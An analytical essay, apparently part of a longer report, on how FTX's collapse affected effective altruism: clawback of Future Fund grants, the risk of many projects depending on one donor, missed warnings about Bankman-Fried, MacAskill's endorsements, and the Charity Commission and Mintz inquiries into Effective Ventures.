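Recipients feared having to repay their grants because of clawback. A bankruptcy estate gathers what the failed firm owned and shares it among its creditors. Under US law, the estate can usually reclaim money the firm gave away while insolvent, even from a recipient who knew of no wrongdoing, because the firm already owed that money to others. This claim reaches back at least two years. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, so all of its grants fell within that period.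 Payments made in the final 90 days, after mid-August 2022, were the most exposed, and many recipients had to return them.

Suppose a researcher received $60,000 in June 2022 for a year's work and had spent $25,000 of it by November. If she carried on, she would be spending another $35,000 that she might later have to repay to the estate from her savings. If she stopped, the project would end with most of its money unspent. The risk of clawback could therefore halt work that was already funded, because for some months nobody could tell the researcher whether the money was hers. Whether she ought to return it was a harder question. Federal prosecutors alleged, according to TIME, that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to pay for charitable contributions, among other things, so returning a grant might help to repay people who had lost their savings.

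In practice the risk depended greatly on the size of the grant. Of the 262 grants in the June update, 41 were for $500,000 or more, and these made up $109 million of the $132 million total. Another 119 were for under $50,000 and totalled about $2 million. The estate paid its lawyers by the hour, so it had good reason to pursue the 41 largest grants and little reason to sue a student over $20,000. But a student could not rule out a lawsuit, and probably could not afford legal advice.

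EV, by contrast, was large enough to be worth suing. By then it was the legal home of CEA, Longview, Giving What We Can and Non-trivial (an education project for students), which together account for about $30.6 million on the public list, a third of the total. It had no policy for projects that ran out of money. Any project that spent a promised grant before it arrived left a gap in EV's accounts, and EV also housed around a dozen other projects, some of which may never have applied to FTX. EV eventually settled with the estate.

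Other funders tried to fill the gap, and Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants. But replacing a donor takes staff as well as money, because someone has to evaluate each application. In a September 2023 comment cited by Skoglund and Jona, Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical AI safety grants, said that all its AI teams were quite understaffed. The teams were probably no better staffed in November 2022, when the requests arrived all at once.

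The loss of expected future funding was larger than the loss of grants already made. Skoglund and Jona estimate that the collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year from what people in EA had expected donors to spend on long-term causes. By the summer of 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth reported that grantmakers in his field, who had complained for years of too few good projects, were short of money. Two new and fairly small funding programmes, Lightspeed Grants and the Nonlinear Network, received about 600 and 500 applications respectively. The Long-Term Future Fund estimated its shortfall at $450,000 a month.

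It is hard to say how much of this shortage was due to FTX. Skoglund and Jona note that the field had been growing quickly, from very roughly 20 technical researchers at the end of 2016 to perhaps 300 by September 2022, so there was more to pay for each year. They also doubt an estimate that major EA funders would spend 30% less on AI safety in 2023, although they agree that spending would probably fall. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023, about twice its 2022 total. Five new grantmaking bodies also started that year, but the four whose budgets Skoglund and Jona could add up had less than $10 million between them. The field survived the loss of FTX, but some projects fared much worse, especially those that had no other donor and no savings.

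### Twenty projects and one donor

A simple example shows why a field should care whether its projects share a donor. Twenty projects of equal size each rely on a donor with a 5% chance of failing in any given year. In one version, every project has its own donor, and the donors fail independently of one another. In the other, all twenty rely on the same donor.

If twenty projects each have a 5% chance of losing their funding in a given year, an average of one project a year loses it, whether they have separate donors or share one. With a shared donor, that average comes from a 5% chance that all twenty lose their funding at once. Each project's own risk is 5% either way.

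If twenty projects have separate donors, the chance that every donor gets through the year is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one project loses its donor is about 64%. The chance that all twenty do is 0.05^20, which is practically zero. If the projects share one donor, there is a 5% chance that all twenty lose it, and otherwise none do.

The shared donor looks much better if judged only by how often something goes wrong. Nineteen years out of twenty pass without trouble, and after a few of those years people may well conclude that the arrangement is safe. With twenty separate donors, something goes wrong in most years, but the trouble is small.

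If the remaining funders have enough staff and spare cash to rescue three projects a year, very few projects with separate donors close. More than three lose their funding in only about 1.6% of years, and usually it is four, so about 0.02 projects close in an average year, or one every fifty years or so. When a shared donor fails, the funders rescue three projects and the other seventeen close. This averages 0.85 closures a year, roughly 45 times as many, although the shared donor is no more likely to fail than each separate donor.

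| | Twenty separate donors | One shared donor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of projects that lose their donor each year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one does | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that five or more do | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance that all twenty do | practically zero | 5% |
| Average closures a year, if others can rescue three | about 0.02 | 0.85 |

The example leaves out some effects that would make the shared case even worse. If one research group closes, the other nineteen can hire its staff and take over its unfinished work, but if seventeen close in the same month, their staff compete for the same few jobs and some will leave the field for good. The field can lose expertise that took years to build, even if money returns a year later.

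It also makes separate donors look safer than they are, because real donors' fortunes are usually related. The fortunes of the Future Fund's four named donors collapsed together. Tallinn's loan to Alameda had been in ether, so a general collapse in crypto prices might have hurt the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the same year as FTX. Judging the risk therefore requires asking what would make donors fail, as well as counting them.

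But a field can't always choose to have twenty donors instead of one. In early 2022 many of the projects on FTX's list would not have existed without its money, and for them a 5% yearly risk of closing, even all at once, was better than not starting. FTX also made the field's funding more diverse, since it was a second large donor beside Open Philanthropy, and a careful adviser in 2022 might have welcomed it for that reason. This suggests that projects should keep several months' pay in reserve, wait for pledged money to arrive before hiring against it, and use a new donor's money to reduce reliance on the old one rather than to double in size.

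### Whether the money kept people quiet

The fund almost certainly exposed its recipients to a shock when FTX collapsed. The more serious charge is that the money made people less willing to ask questions about Bankman-Fried.

There is good reason to suspect that dependence on FTX money discouraged people from questioning FTX. By the summer of 2022 more than 100 people had FTX budgets to hand out, more than 50 others could recommend grants, and 262 awards had gone out. Many of the best-informed people in EA and AI safety must have been among them. They had something to lose by asking awkward questions, and so did friends and colleagues who hoped to apply. Even without being threatened, a person who doubts a donor but depends on him can easily decide that someone else should raise the doubt.

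There is less direct evidence. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among Alameda's first staff, wrote in a comment under the team's resignation statement that he had not spoken earlier because he feared making "powerful enemies in the EA community". He was describing a fear of people more than of losing a grant, which fits what TIME's witnesses said about Bankman-Fried's standing. Vaughan also thought that most of those who left Alameda in 2018 had signed non-disclosure agreements in return for severance pay. Two of those who had left replied that their agreements did not bar them from criticising the firm, and Vaughan's source, a former employee, admitted to having probably misremembered. One of the two who replied also disputed Vaughan's account of the split.

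Some outsiders did ask basic questions. Under the launch post, staff at several University of California campuses asked for the foundation's address, full name and charitable status, which they needed to process grants. The Irvine campus had been unable to confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity. Readers downvoted a question from the Santa Cruz campus below zero, until another reader objected that this was unfair. The downvotes suggest some impatience with paperwork, and perhaps with people outside the movement, but not much more. A tax letter could confirm that the charity existed but not whether FTX was lending out its customers' deposits, and a researcher with a three-month grant could not have audited the exchange.

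The fund also paid for criticism of EA. Its list includes $100,000 in prizes for essays criticising the movement's theory or work, and $46,000 for six months of research on criticisms of it. That counts against the idea that the fund's staff wanted a compliant community. But essays about EA's ideas and projects were unlikely to examine the sponsor's finances.

Open Philanthropy had its own billionaire donors and did not need FTX's money, so it offers a partial test of whether dependence on a donor was the main reason the warnings were ignored. Karnofsky reportedly heard the warnings in 2018 (he did not respond to TIME), but there is no public sign that they had more effect at Open Philanthropy than at CEA. The test is weak, because even a rich funder might have welcomed a partner to share the cost. Still, together with the early date of the warnings, it suggests that the grants explain little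 of the original failure to follow up.

The complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty could still have mattered later, most likely among the five people who ran the fund. Two of them, MacAskill and Beckstead, had reportedly heard such complaints. In 2022 both were helping to spend his money on the causes they thought most important, which would have made it hard to reopen the matter. Nobody has produced evidence that either of them held back a doubt for this reason, and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's questions. When news of FTX's troubles broke, all five resigned within days, writing that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded their work. By then the reason for asking was obvious. Asking in February, before the first grant, would have been harder but would have protected many more people.

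## Doubts, forecasts and endorsements in 2021 and 2022

Some people doubted FTX while it was giving money away, and a few of them told others. They worried mostly about how the exchange handled money, whereas the complaints of 2018 had been about how Bankman-Fried treated his partners and investors. Meanwhile, leading figures in EA praised him on podcasts and in print.

### A private forecast of 10%

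The fullest account of these doubts comes from a commenter under MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX*. In November 2021 they privately estimated a 10% chance per year that FTX's customers would lose funds, and in March 2022 they lowered the estimate to 5%. The commenter at first recalled forecasting that customers would be safe, then corrected the comment after checking a prediction log. They expected any loss to come from a hack, or from risky investments that left FTX without the cash to cover one, and did not foresee fraud.

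According to the commenter, several people had reservations in 2021 beyond the old quarrel at Alameda. Some warned that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, including on large purchases of its own tokens to hold up their price. Others advised against naming the Future Fund after FTX or associating more closely with Bankman-Fried. If the warning about the tokens was accurate, it described a problem close to the one that brought FTX down, Alameda's reliance on FTT.

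The commenter told one person about all of these issues, who was not alarmed and later forgot most of them. Other people were busy, uninterested or nervous about passing on sensitive information. The commenter admits to not having tried hard enough, and thinks much of the information may never have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. This supports the claim about personal trust without requiring bad faith, since someone known to admire a donor will probably hear fewer doubts about him.

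It was also unclear what a listener should have done. A 10% risk of a hack is a good reason for customers to keep less money on an exchange, but it isn't evidence about the founder's honesty. The commenter never thought to ask whether FTX kept customers' money separate, because they knew little about financial regulation. In 2023 they came across an article, written around 2018, about a broker that had mixed its customers' money with that of an associated trading firm. They wrote that reading it in 2021 would probably have led them to suspect FTX of the same thing. The commenter lacked ordinary knowledge of how brokers fail, which EA's leaders could have gained by hiring someone who had it.

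The commenter became less worried because FTX survived a crash in crypto prices, the venture capital firm Sequoia invested in it, and it obtained an audit under standard American accounting rules. By late 2022 the commenter knew of nobody who still put the risk at 10% or more. The commenter's relief was evidently sincere, since they lost some of their savings in the bankruptcy.

Another commenter under MacAskill's post quotes a message that Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported in The New Yorker in 2022. In it, an unnamed member of a Slack channel for EA leaders warned that Bankman-Fried's reputation was "very bad" in some circles, that some people tied it closely to EA, and that it might get much worse. The member admitted to having no data on how likely that was, called it a major public relations vulnerability, and assumed that the people handling publicity were already working on it. So at least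 one person in the channel saw the danger of EA being tied to him. But the message was about what others thought of Bankman-Fried, and a publicity team would naturally prepare for bad press before trying to find out whether he deserved his reputation.

A forum post written after the collapse, *How could we have avoided this*, lists other things people could have known. Bankman-Fried's wealth made up a very high proportion of the money committed to EA, so anything that ruined him would be a catastrophe for the movement. Peter Wildeford, an EA researcher and forecaster, had pointed out the possible risk to EA's reputation six months earlier. The post also alleges that FTX's chief compliance officer had behaved fraudulently in the past, citing material from August 2021. If the allegation is true, an ordinary background check would have found this more than a year before the collapse.

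### The odds on Metaculus

A more public estimate was much lower. It came from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. The Metaculus question *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* (2021) covered defaults up to the end of 2022. It opened in May 2021, closed on 22 March 2022 and attracted 39 forecasters. MacAskill gives the final forecast as 1.3%. The site now displays 2%, with a range from 1% to 5%, possibly because it combines the individual forecasts differently.

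Only nine months of 2022 remained when the question closed. Over nine months, the private forecast of 5% a year comes to about 4%, roughly three times MacAskill's figure. MacAskill argues that the forecasters would have given an even lower chance to what happened, a huge default caused by misconduct.

On similar Metaculus questions about two other exchanges, forecasters gave 5% to *Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* and 3% to *Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets*. The forecasts may date from different months, so the gaps between them mean little, but FTX did not stand out as riskier than the others.

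MacAskill called the low forecast a knock against prediction markets, and a commenter objected that Metaculus is not a market, since nobody stakes money there. The forecasters were 39 volunteers who had no access to FTX's accounts and were mostly judging from public news. Their forecast is good evidence that the fraud was not common knowledge in March 2022, but much weaker evidence about what someone could have learned by asking FTX for documents or talking to the people who had left Alameda.

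### What MacAskill said in public

An employee of Forethought, a research organisation linked to MacAskill, has compiled a list of MacAskill's public remarks about Bankman-Fried before the collapse, along with some that came out later. The list includes podcasts, an essay, press interviews and an appearance on *The Daily Show*. The compiler asks readers to send in anything missing.

In these remarks, MacAskill mostly presented Bankman-Fried as proof that earning to give works. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded, that Bankman-Fried intended to give away about 99% of his wealth, which Forbes then estimated at $24 billion. In an essay on EA's funding, MacAskill called it "awesome, and totally the right call" that Bankman-Fried was a vegan who drove a Toyota Corolla. He told one interviewer that Bankman-Fried was on course to donate more than anyone in history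 before the age of 35, in significant part because the two had met.

He did warn in the essay that crypto fortunes are volatile and hard to value. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he said he was "remarkably aligned" with Bankman-Fried on some issues, and that their biggest disagreement was about caution, with Bankman-Fried the more gung-ho. A listener would have taken this as a difference in temperament. None of the listed remarks mentions that half of Alameda's staff had walked out in 2018.

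On the economist Steven Levitt's podcast *People I (Mostly) Admire*, MacAskill discussed whether people who take highly paid jobs so that they can donate end up keeping the money. He said he had once worried that they would, but that this didn't seem to be happening among those most engaged in EA, and that Bankman-Fried was the biggest success story. He thought the community helped, because its members praise people who keep their promises to give and may be cooler towards those who don't. This plausibly explains why people keep donating, but praise for giving puts no pressure on anyone to earn the money honestly, and a donor who fears losing that praise might even take bigger risks to keep donating.

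MacAskill's own checks had the same gap. When he got back in touch with Bankman-Fried in early 2021, he mainly wanted to know whether Bankman-Fried, newly a billionaire, still planned to donate. Before advising the Future Fund, he asked a successful crypto investor with no link to EA what they thought of Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." Asking an outsider was sensible, but the answer was about Bankman-Fried's standing in the industry, which was hardly in doubt by then.

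80,000 Hours also promoted Bankman-Fried. It interviewed him as a positive example of someone ambitiously pursuing a high-impact career, and introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to EA and longtermist projects. On 17 November 2022 it added a note to the transcript withdrawing the endorsement.

Some of the praise also rested on Bankman-Fried's modest way of life, which critics have accused MacAskill of misrepresenting. MacAskill denies this, and says he hates having helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation at all. He knew about the $30 million penthouse in the Bahamas, which Bankman-Fried shared with nine flatmates, and press profiles had mentioned it. When he asked FTX's Nishad Singh about it, Singh said they would have preferred something less luxurious, but the islands had few suitable places for staff to live. MacAskill otherwise saw long hours, shabby clothes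 and home-cooked vegan dinners. The penthouse was weak evidence of fraud, since plenty of honest billionaires live in one. But a forum commenter wrote in November 2022 that they had believed the stories of an old car and a beanbag by the desk, and wondered why people who had visited the Bahamas had not corrected them.

MacAskill also tried to keep some distance between EA and the company. He told Clearer Thinking that Bankman-Fried wanted everything called the FTX Foundation, and that he himself pushed for the separate name Future Fund because he did not want a charity's name tied to a crypto company. He was uneasy when Bankman-Fried began to speak for EA in the media, then relaxed because the coverage was so favourable. Journalists were enthusiastic partly because of Bankman-Fried's links with a charitable movement, so EA and the press were to some extent reassuring each other.

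### The message to Elon Musk

MacAskill gave his most direct endorsement of Bankman-Fried privately, in texts to Elon Musk. On 29 March 2022, a month after the Future Fund opened, he suggested that Musk and Bankman-Fried might buy Twitter together. The messages became public in a Delaware court case that September. According to Fortune (2022), MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had long been interested in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world", and that he could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion and might manage as much as $15 billion with outside financing. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well.

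Musk was more cautious. Blockworks' *Sam Bankman-Fried, Elon Musk Weighed ‘Joint Effort’ to Acquire Twitter* reports that he doubted whether Bankman-Fried had billions in liquid funds. Musk's text messages suggest that he dismissed Bankman-Fried, but Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reports that the two later spoke by phone and that Bankman-Fried then backed away. Semafor confirmed the call and reported FTX's claim that Bankman-Fried kept an existing stake in Twitter when Musk took over.

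In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill explains that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment that would leave him with more to give away. MacAskill says he had no strong view on the investment and only wanted to introduce the two men. He was in touch with Musk, he explains, because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth and it mattered a great deal how well he gave it. Another forum commenter found this explanation astonishing, since MacAskill had also named sums and vouched for Bankman-Fried. Both accounts are partly true. MacAskill had no part in the negotiations, but an introduction from a trusted person carries weight, and Musk had directly asked him for more than an introduction.

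MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried's commitment to the future, which he had good reason to believe in after watching it for nearly ten years. Musk was considering a business deal and needed to know whether Bankman-Fried kept his word and had the money. MacAskill believed the complaints from Alameda were out of date, but he could have passed them on in a sentence, or said that he knew Bankman-Fried as a donor and had never done business with him.

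### Professional investors missed it too

FTX raised about $2 billion from outside investors. Sequoia put in about $200 million, and the Japanese group SoftBank and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan put in about $100 million each. These investors had professional analysts and could ask for accounts before investing. One defence of the effective altruists is that if these investors found nothing wrong, a few philosophers running a grant programme could hardly have done better.

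Jeff Kaufman (2022), in *If Professional Investors Missed This*, accepted part of this. Kaufman, a long-standing member of EA, disclosed that FTX may have paid for some of his work. He thought it wrong to call FTX an obvious fraud, because a young founder, large profits and an office in the Bahamas are reasons for scrutiny rather than strong signs of crime. But he thought the comparison with investors excused EA too easily, because EA had far more to lose.

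Suppose an investor pays $100 million for shares in a young company. There is a 50% chance that the shares become worth $400 million, a 45% chance that the company fails honestly and a 5% chance that it is a fraud. The investor loses everything if the company fails or is a fraud, so the expected profit is $100 million. A perfect fraud check would save the investor 5% of $100 million, or $5 million on average. But if the check is slow and annoying enough to create a 10% chance that the founder takes a rival's money instead, it costs the investor about $10 million in expected profit, which is more than it saves.

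Suppose a charity accepts $10 million from the same founder. If he is a fraud, it has to repay money, close projects and win back other donors, at a total cost of $50 million. With a 5% chance of fraud, its expected loss is $2.5 million. An inquiry that costs $200,000 and catches only one fraud in four would save $625,000 on average. The charity can therefore have good reason to check the founder even when an investor facing the same 5% risk does not.

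FTX's investors do seem to have skipped some due diligence. An opinion article in Fortune (2022), published six days after the bankruptcy, argued that venture capital firms had neglected basic checks while giving Bankman-Fried large sums, and that their money had helped FTX win customers. MacAskill has since said he learned from Kaufman's post not to rely on venture capitalists to detect fraud, because they lose little more when a company fails through fraud than when it fails honestly.

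A reader of Kaufman's post reasonably objected that having more to lose gives a charity a reason to look harder but does not make the fraud easier to see. The reader compared precautions to a seatbelt, which people wear without predicting a crash. On this view, EA's leaders were at fault less for failing to predict FTX's collapse than for failing to plan for it, which required no special insight.

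Professional traders are a better comparison than venture capitalists because they kept much of their capital on FTX, would have gone out of business if it disappeared, and had no share in FTX's profits to make up for the risk. FTX employees also had a lot to lose, and some kept their life savings there. Most of the legal and compliance staff resigned after the collapse, apparently because they had not known about the fraud. Michael Lewis, who followed Bankman-Fried around for his book and could see almost anything he asked for, noticed no signs of fraud either. This makes it very hard to believe that an adviser who visited a few times a year should have detected the theft.

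Traders could protect themselves in a way that a charity could not, though, because they could withdraw their money within an hour. Some saw the news about Alameda's balance sheet and withdrew everything a couple of days before FTX stopped paying. Being able to leave so quickly let traders tolerate a good deal of uncertainty about an exchange. EA had spent years associating itself with Bankman-Fried and could not undo that in a few days.

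EA's leaders were also under no pressure to close a deal, unlike the investors, whose silence had little bearing on the complaints of 2018.

### How much suspicion was reasonable

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, helps to distinguish suspecting a fraud from proving one. The odds of fraud are the probability that there is fraud divided by the probability that there is not. Bayes' rule updates these odds by multiplying them by how many times likelier the evidence would be if there were fraud than if there were not.

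In an example with invented numbers, the initial chance that a young crypto exchange is committing a serious fraud is 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. Several former colleagues then report that the founder misled people about money. If such reports are five times as likely about a fraudster as about an honest founder, the odds become 10 to 98, a chance of about 9%. Leading investors then back the exchange. If a fraudulent exchange is half as likely as an honest one to get such backing, the odds fall to 5 to 98, a chance of about 5%.

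Counting companies gives the same result. In this version, half of the frauds and a tenth of the honest companies attract such reports, and investors then back 40% of the remaining frauds and 80% of the remaining honest companies.

| Companies still matching the evidence | Frauds | Honest | Share that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 exchanges | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Former colleagues report dishonesty | 10 | 98 | 9% |
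| Leading investors back it as well | 4 | 78 | 5% |

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the starting chance is 10%, which some people would think fair for an unregulated industry, the same evidence raises it to about 22%. With the original starting chance, if the reports are ten times as likely when the person is a fraudster, the chance after the investors' backing is 9% instead of 5%. Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, suggested that certain character traits might make a person in such a position five or ten times as likely to commit a massive fraud. MacAskill thought that was probably right but doubted that anyone could measure the traits well.

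It is also easy to count reassurances from the same source separately, when together they should count as little more than one. The commenter with the prediction log had felt reassured by Sequoia's investment, the audit and FTX's survival of the crash. Halving the odds for each would lower a 9% estimate to just over 1%, close to the Metaculus figure. But the investors and auditors probably relied on records from the same few managers, and FTX may have survived partly because of the fraud, since Bankman-Fried's deputies testified that he used customers' deposits to cover Alameda's losses.

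If the chance of fraud was 5%, accusing Bankman-Fried would have been unjust, because nineteen out of twenty founders accused on those odds would be honest. It would still have been fair to ask him for proof. Suppose that four out of five honest exchanges would let outside accountants check their customers' deposits, and that only one in five fraudulent exchanges could pass or fake such a check. A clean result would lower the 5% to about 1%. A refusal would raise it to about 17%, which would not prove fraud but would be ample reason for a charity to stop vouching for the donor and avoid depending on his money.

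### What a check could have found

FTX had already been audited, so asking for an audit would not have been enough. Customers needed to know whether, on a given day, the exchange held the coins and dollars it owed them, and whether any of those assets had gone to Alameda. To answer that, an accountant would have needed both companies' records, as well as balances confirmed directly by the banks. Simply asking who owned the bank accounts that received customers' dollars might have exposed Alameda's involvement.

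Nobody in EA had a legal right to see any of this. Investors in private companies have no such right either, as one of Kaufman's readers pointed out, but they get information by refusing to invest without it. Likewise, a grantmaker can refuse to join a foundation, and a charity can refuse its money. Some members worried that such demands would offend donors. One suggested matching the checks to the risk. Bankman-Fried's fortune was new, came from a private company in a poorly regulated industry, and was not yet committed to charity, so he would have warranted far more scrutiny than someone donating shares in an ordinary listed company.

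Asking how FTX was run would have been easier than asking about theft. MacAskill puts most weight on the gaps in FTX's governance, such as the missing board, because anyone can check whether a company has a board, whereas opinions of Bankman-Fried's character in 2021 would have been mixed. Greenberg replied that character still matters because it combines with incentives, and a worse person needs less temptation to do wrong. MacAskill's point is more practical for a charity. Missing controls are probably common in fast-growing start-ups, so they are weak evidence of theft, but they are strong evidence that nobody could stop a founder who tried to steal.

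A commenter asked MacAskill whether he or anyone else at the fund had known about the missing board in late 2021, or had asked about it. His post does not answer this. Another commenter thought checking was the job of Beckstead, who became president of the FTX Foundation in November 2021. Beckstead has not publicly described what he checked.

By September 2022 there were a few odd signs. Earlier that year, Bankman-Fried had told Beckstead that he wanted to donate less than planned, though still about $100 million over the next year, and the fall in crypto prices seemed to explain it. Then, on MacAskill's last trip to the Bahamas, Lewis mentioned that Bankman-Fried was trying to raise money for FTX from Saudi investors. MacAskill disliked the idea and found it strange enough to ask Singh, the FTX executive he knew best, whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no.

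Singh later pleaded guilty to his part in the fraud, although MacAskill is unsure how much Singh knew when they spoke. MacAskill had noticed something odd and asked about it two months before the collapse, which is more than many investors did. But he asked a friend inside the company who had strong reasons to reassure him, and he had no documents to check the answer against.

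## Effective Ventures: overlapping roles, two investigations and the reforms

About a third of the money on the Future Fund's public list went to projects legally housed at Effective Ventures (EV). Two of EV's trustees also had roles in Bankman-Fried's foundation, so the people best placed to question him on EV's behalf were helping to give his money away.

### A dozen projects inside one charity

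EV began in 2011 as an umbrella for two small projects, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. It then took on more projects as their fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor employs a project's staff, holds its money and signs its contracts, because the project is not a legal entity of its own. This lets a new project start work without first setting up a charity. By November 2022 EV housed eleven projects and three independent researchers. The projects included CEA, Longview, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that EV had bought that April for conferences.

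Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, EV UK and EV US. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), EV UK was the sole member of EV US until December 2022, a position similar to being a company's only shareholder. Each charity had volunteer trustees but no chief executive, so the trustees made the executive decisions. The projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million. EV's only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered every project in Britain, and EV had no in-house lawyer in America.

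Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of EV US in January 2023 and now runs CEA, says that EV's systems suited a much smaller organisation. The trustees gave EV more time than charity trustees usually do, but they had to split it among so many projects that each got less attention than normal. For example, a trustee who gave 15 hours a month, when five is typical, would have about 80 minutes for each of the eleven projects.

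Projects in the same charity also shared its liabilities. For example, four projects might each have $3 million in the bank when one of them, having spent $10 million from a donor, learns that the donor was a fraudster. If all four belong to one charity, the donor's bankruptcy estate can claim against the whole $12 million, and the three projects that never took the money may lose most of theirs. If they are separate charities, the estate can reach only the $3 million held by the project that took the money. The other three are safe, but the fraudster's victims recover $7 million less. Donors can sometimes protect a gift by legally restricting it to one purpose, so real cases are less stark. EV had no policy for what to do when one project endangered the others.

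### Two trustees with two roles

In 2022 Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. Both were also trustees of EV UK, and trustees must act only in their charity's interests. The two roles were usually compatible, since the foundation wanted good projects to fund and EV's projects needed funding. They conflicted on rarer questions, such as whether EV should take FTX's money, or how far it should rely on grants that had not arrived. A trustee without ties to FTX could have asked for evidence that the money was sound. To do the same, Beckstead would have had to ask about the source of his own foundation's money, and MacAskill about a donor he had praised in public.

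The overlap mattered whether or not either man gained personally. It gave the foundation detailed knowledge of EV's projects, which can be useful to a funder, but there is no sign that it gave EV any better knowledge of FTX's finances.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

On 19 November 2022, eight days after the bankruptcy, EV UK reported a serious incident to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. EV UK then held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. By early December the trustees had excluded colleagues with a conflict of interest from all discussion of the bankruptcy. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December and published its findings on 22 May 2024.

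The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) examined the risk to the charity's assets and whether the trustees had met their legal duty to protect them. It also examined how the trustees governed the charity, including their relationships with its funders and how they handled conflicts of interest.

On the first, the Commission praised the trustees for having "acted diligently and quickly". They set the FTX money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering, which protects someone who suspects that property is criminal but needs to deal with it. They later took independent legal advice and decided to return the money.

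The Commission was more critical of governance. Because Beckstead and MacAskill had roles on both sides, it was unclear at any given time whether they were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. EV UK's governing document explained how to manage conflicts, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise and report them. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. EV UK also had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission nevertheless found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

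That last finding deserves some weight, since the Commission used its legal powers several times to demand documents from the trustees and third parties. But a charity that does not ask its trustees to declare conflicts will have few records of any they failed to manage. The finding is therefore good evidence that nobody exploited the overlap, but weaker evidence that someone was checking it.

The inquiry also left out most of what people wanted to know about EA and FTX. The Commission judged how the trustees protected the charity's property after the collapse. Its report does not discuss whether they looked into FTX before accepting its money, or what anyone had heard about Bankman-Fried. The inquiry covered only the British charity, EV UK, which returned $4,246,503 to the FTX estate. That was about a sixth of what the two charities repaid, which suggests that most of the FTX money had gone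 to EV US, outside the Commission's remit.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report and said that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing". That is a reasonable summary if wrongdoing means misconduct, but the Commission did not use the phrase. EV also quoted the Commission's conclusion that the trustees had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", but left out the start of the sentence, which identifies "these things" as "weaknesses within the charity and its governance".

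### The Mintz investigation

Soon after the collapse, EV hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. The lawyer in charge had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the Manhattan office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They finished in September 2023, and EV announced the result that December. The legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000.

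Mintz found no evidence that any of EV's employees, project leaders or trustees had known about the fraud. This is very probably correct. The three deputies who cooperated with prosecutors testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that only they and he had known, and cooperating witnesses have good reason to name anyone else who was involved.

The finding concerns knowledge of the fraud, though, not of the earlier complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty, so it is consistent with both TIME's and MacAskill's accounts of the warnings. The investigators looked at EV's relationship with Alameda as well as with FTX, so they may well have collected evidence about who warned whom and about CEA's reported internal investigation in 2019, but outsiders can't tell because EV has not published a report. When Robinson announced the result, he acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern.

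It is also unclear whether Mintz found any fault, such as carelessness, with anyone. According to Robinson, EV's leaders wanted to learn whether anyone had been involved in wrongdoing at FTX, or had done anything else that should affect whether they held influential positions. EV has publicly answered only the first question. Robinson says he has seen no evidence of people knowingly contributing to fraud beyond what is already public about Bankman-Fried and his inner circle. The finding did not cover people outside EV, such as Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy.

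EV kept the details private partly because some witnesses had spoken in confidence and had not agreed to publication. Publishing could also waive legal privilege, which lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers from an opponent in court. EV had commissioned the investigation partly to show the Charity Commission that it was dealing with its problems, and partly to prepare for a possible claim by the FTX estate. That second purpose made it hard to turn the investigation into a public account of EV's mistakes. Now that the estate's claim is settled, the concern about privilege is probably weaker, but the duty to protect witnesses' confidence remains. Some members of EA have called for a wider public inquiry instead, which Robinson opposes.

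### Paying the money back

EV UK and EV US settled with the FTX estate in 2023 for $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. That is less than the $30.6 million the Future Fund listed for EV's projects, probably because some of the promised money never arrived.

EV got no discount, but settling removed the risk of a long lawsuit that might have frightened off other donors. Robinson said all the settlement money had either come from FTX or been set aside with the original donor's knowledge and support. This was meant to reassure people that their future donations would not be used to pay it. The statement also suggests that another donor paid part of the settlement, since EV's projects had already spent some of the FTX money.

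### Why EV's staff said so little

In the months after the collapse, members of EA complained that the people who knew most were saying least. One reason was that EV's staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about FTX in November and December 2022. EV relaxed this rule slightly in late December. From February 2023, staff needed approval only to discuss EV's relationship with FTX or EV's legal structure, and EV later narrowed the rule to the settlement, its legal implications and EV's structure.

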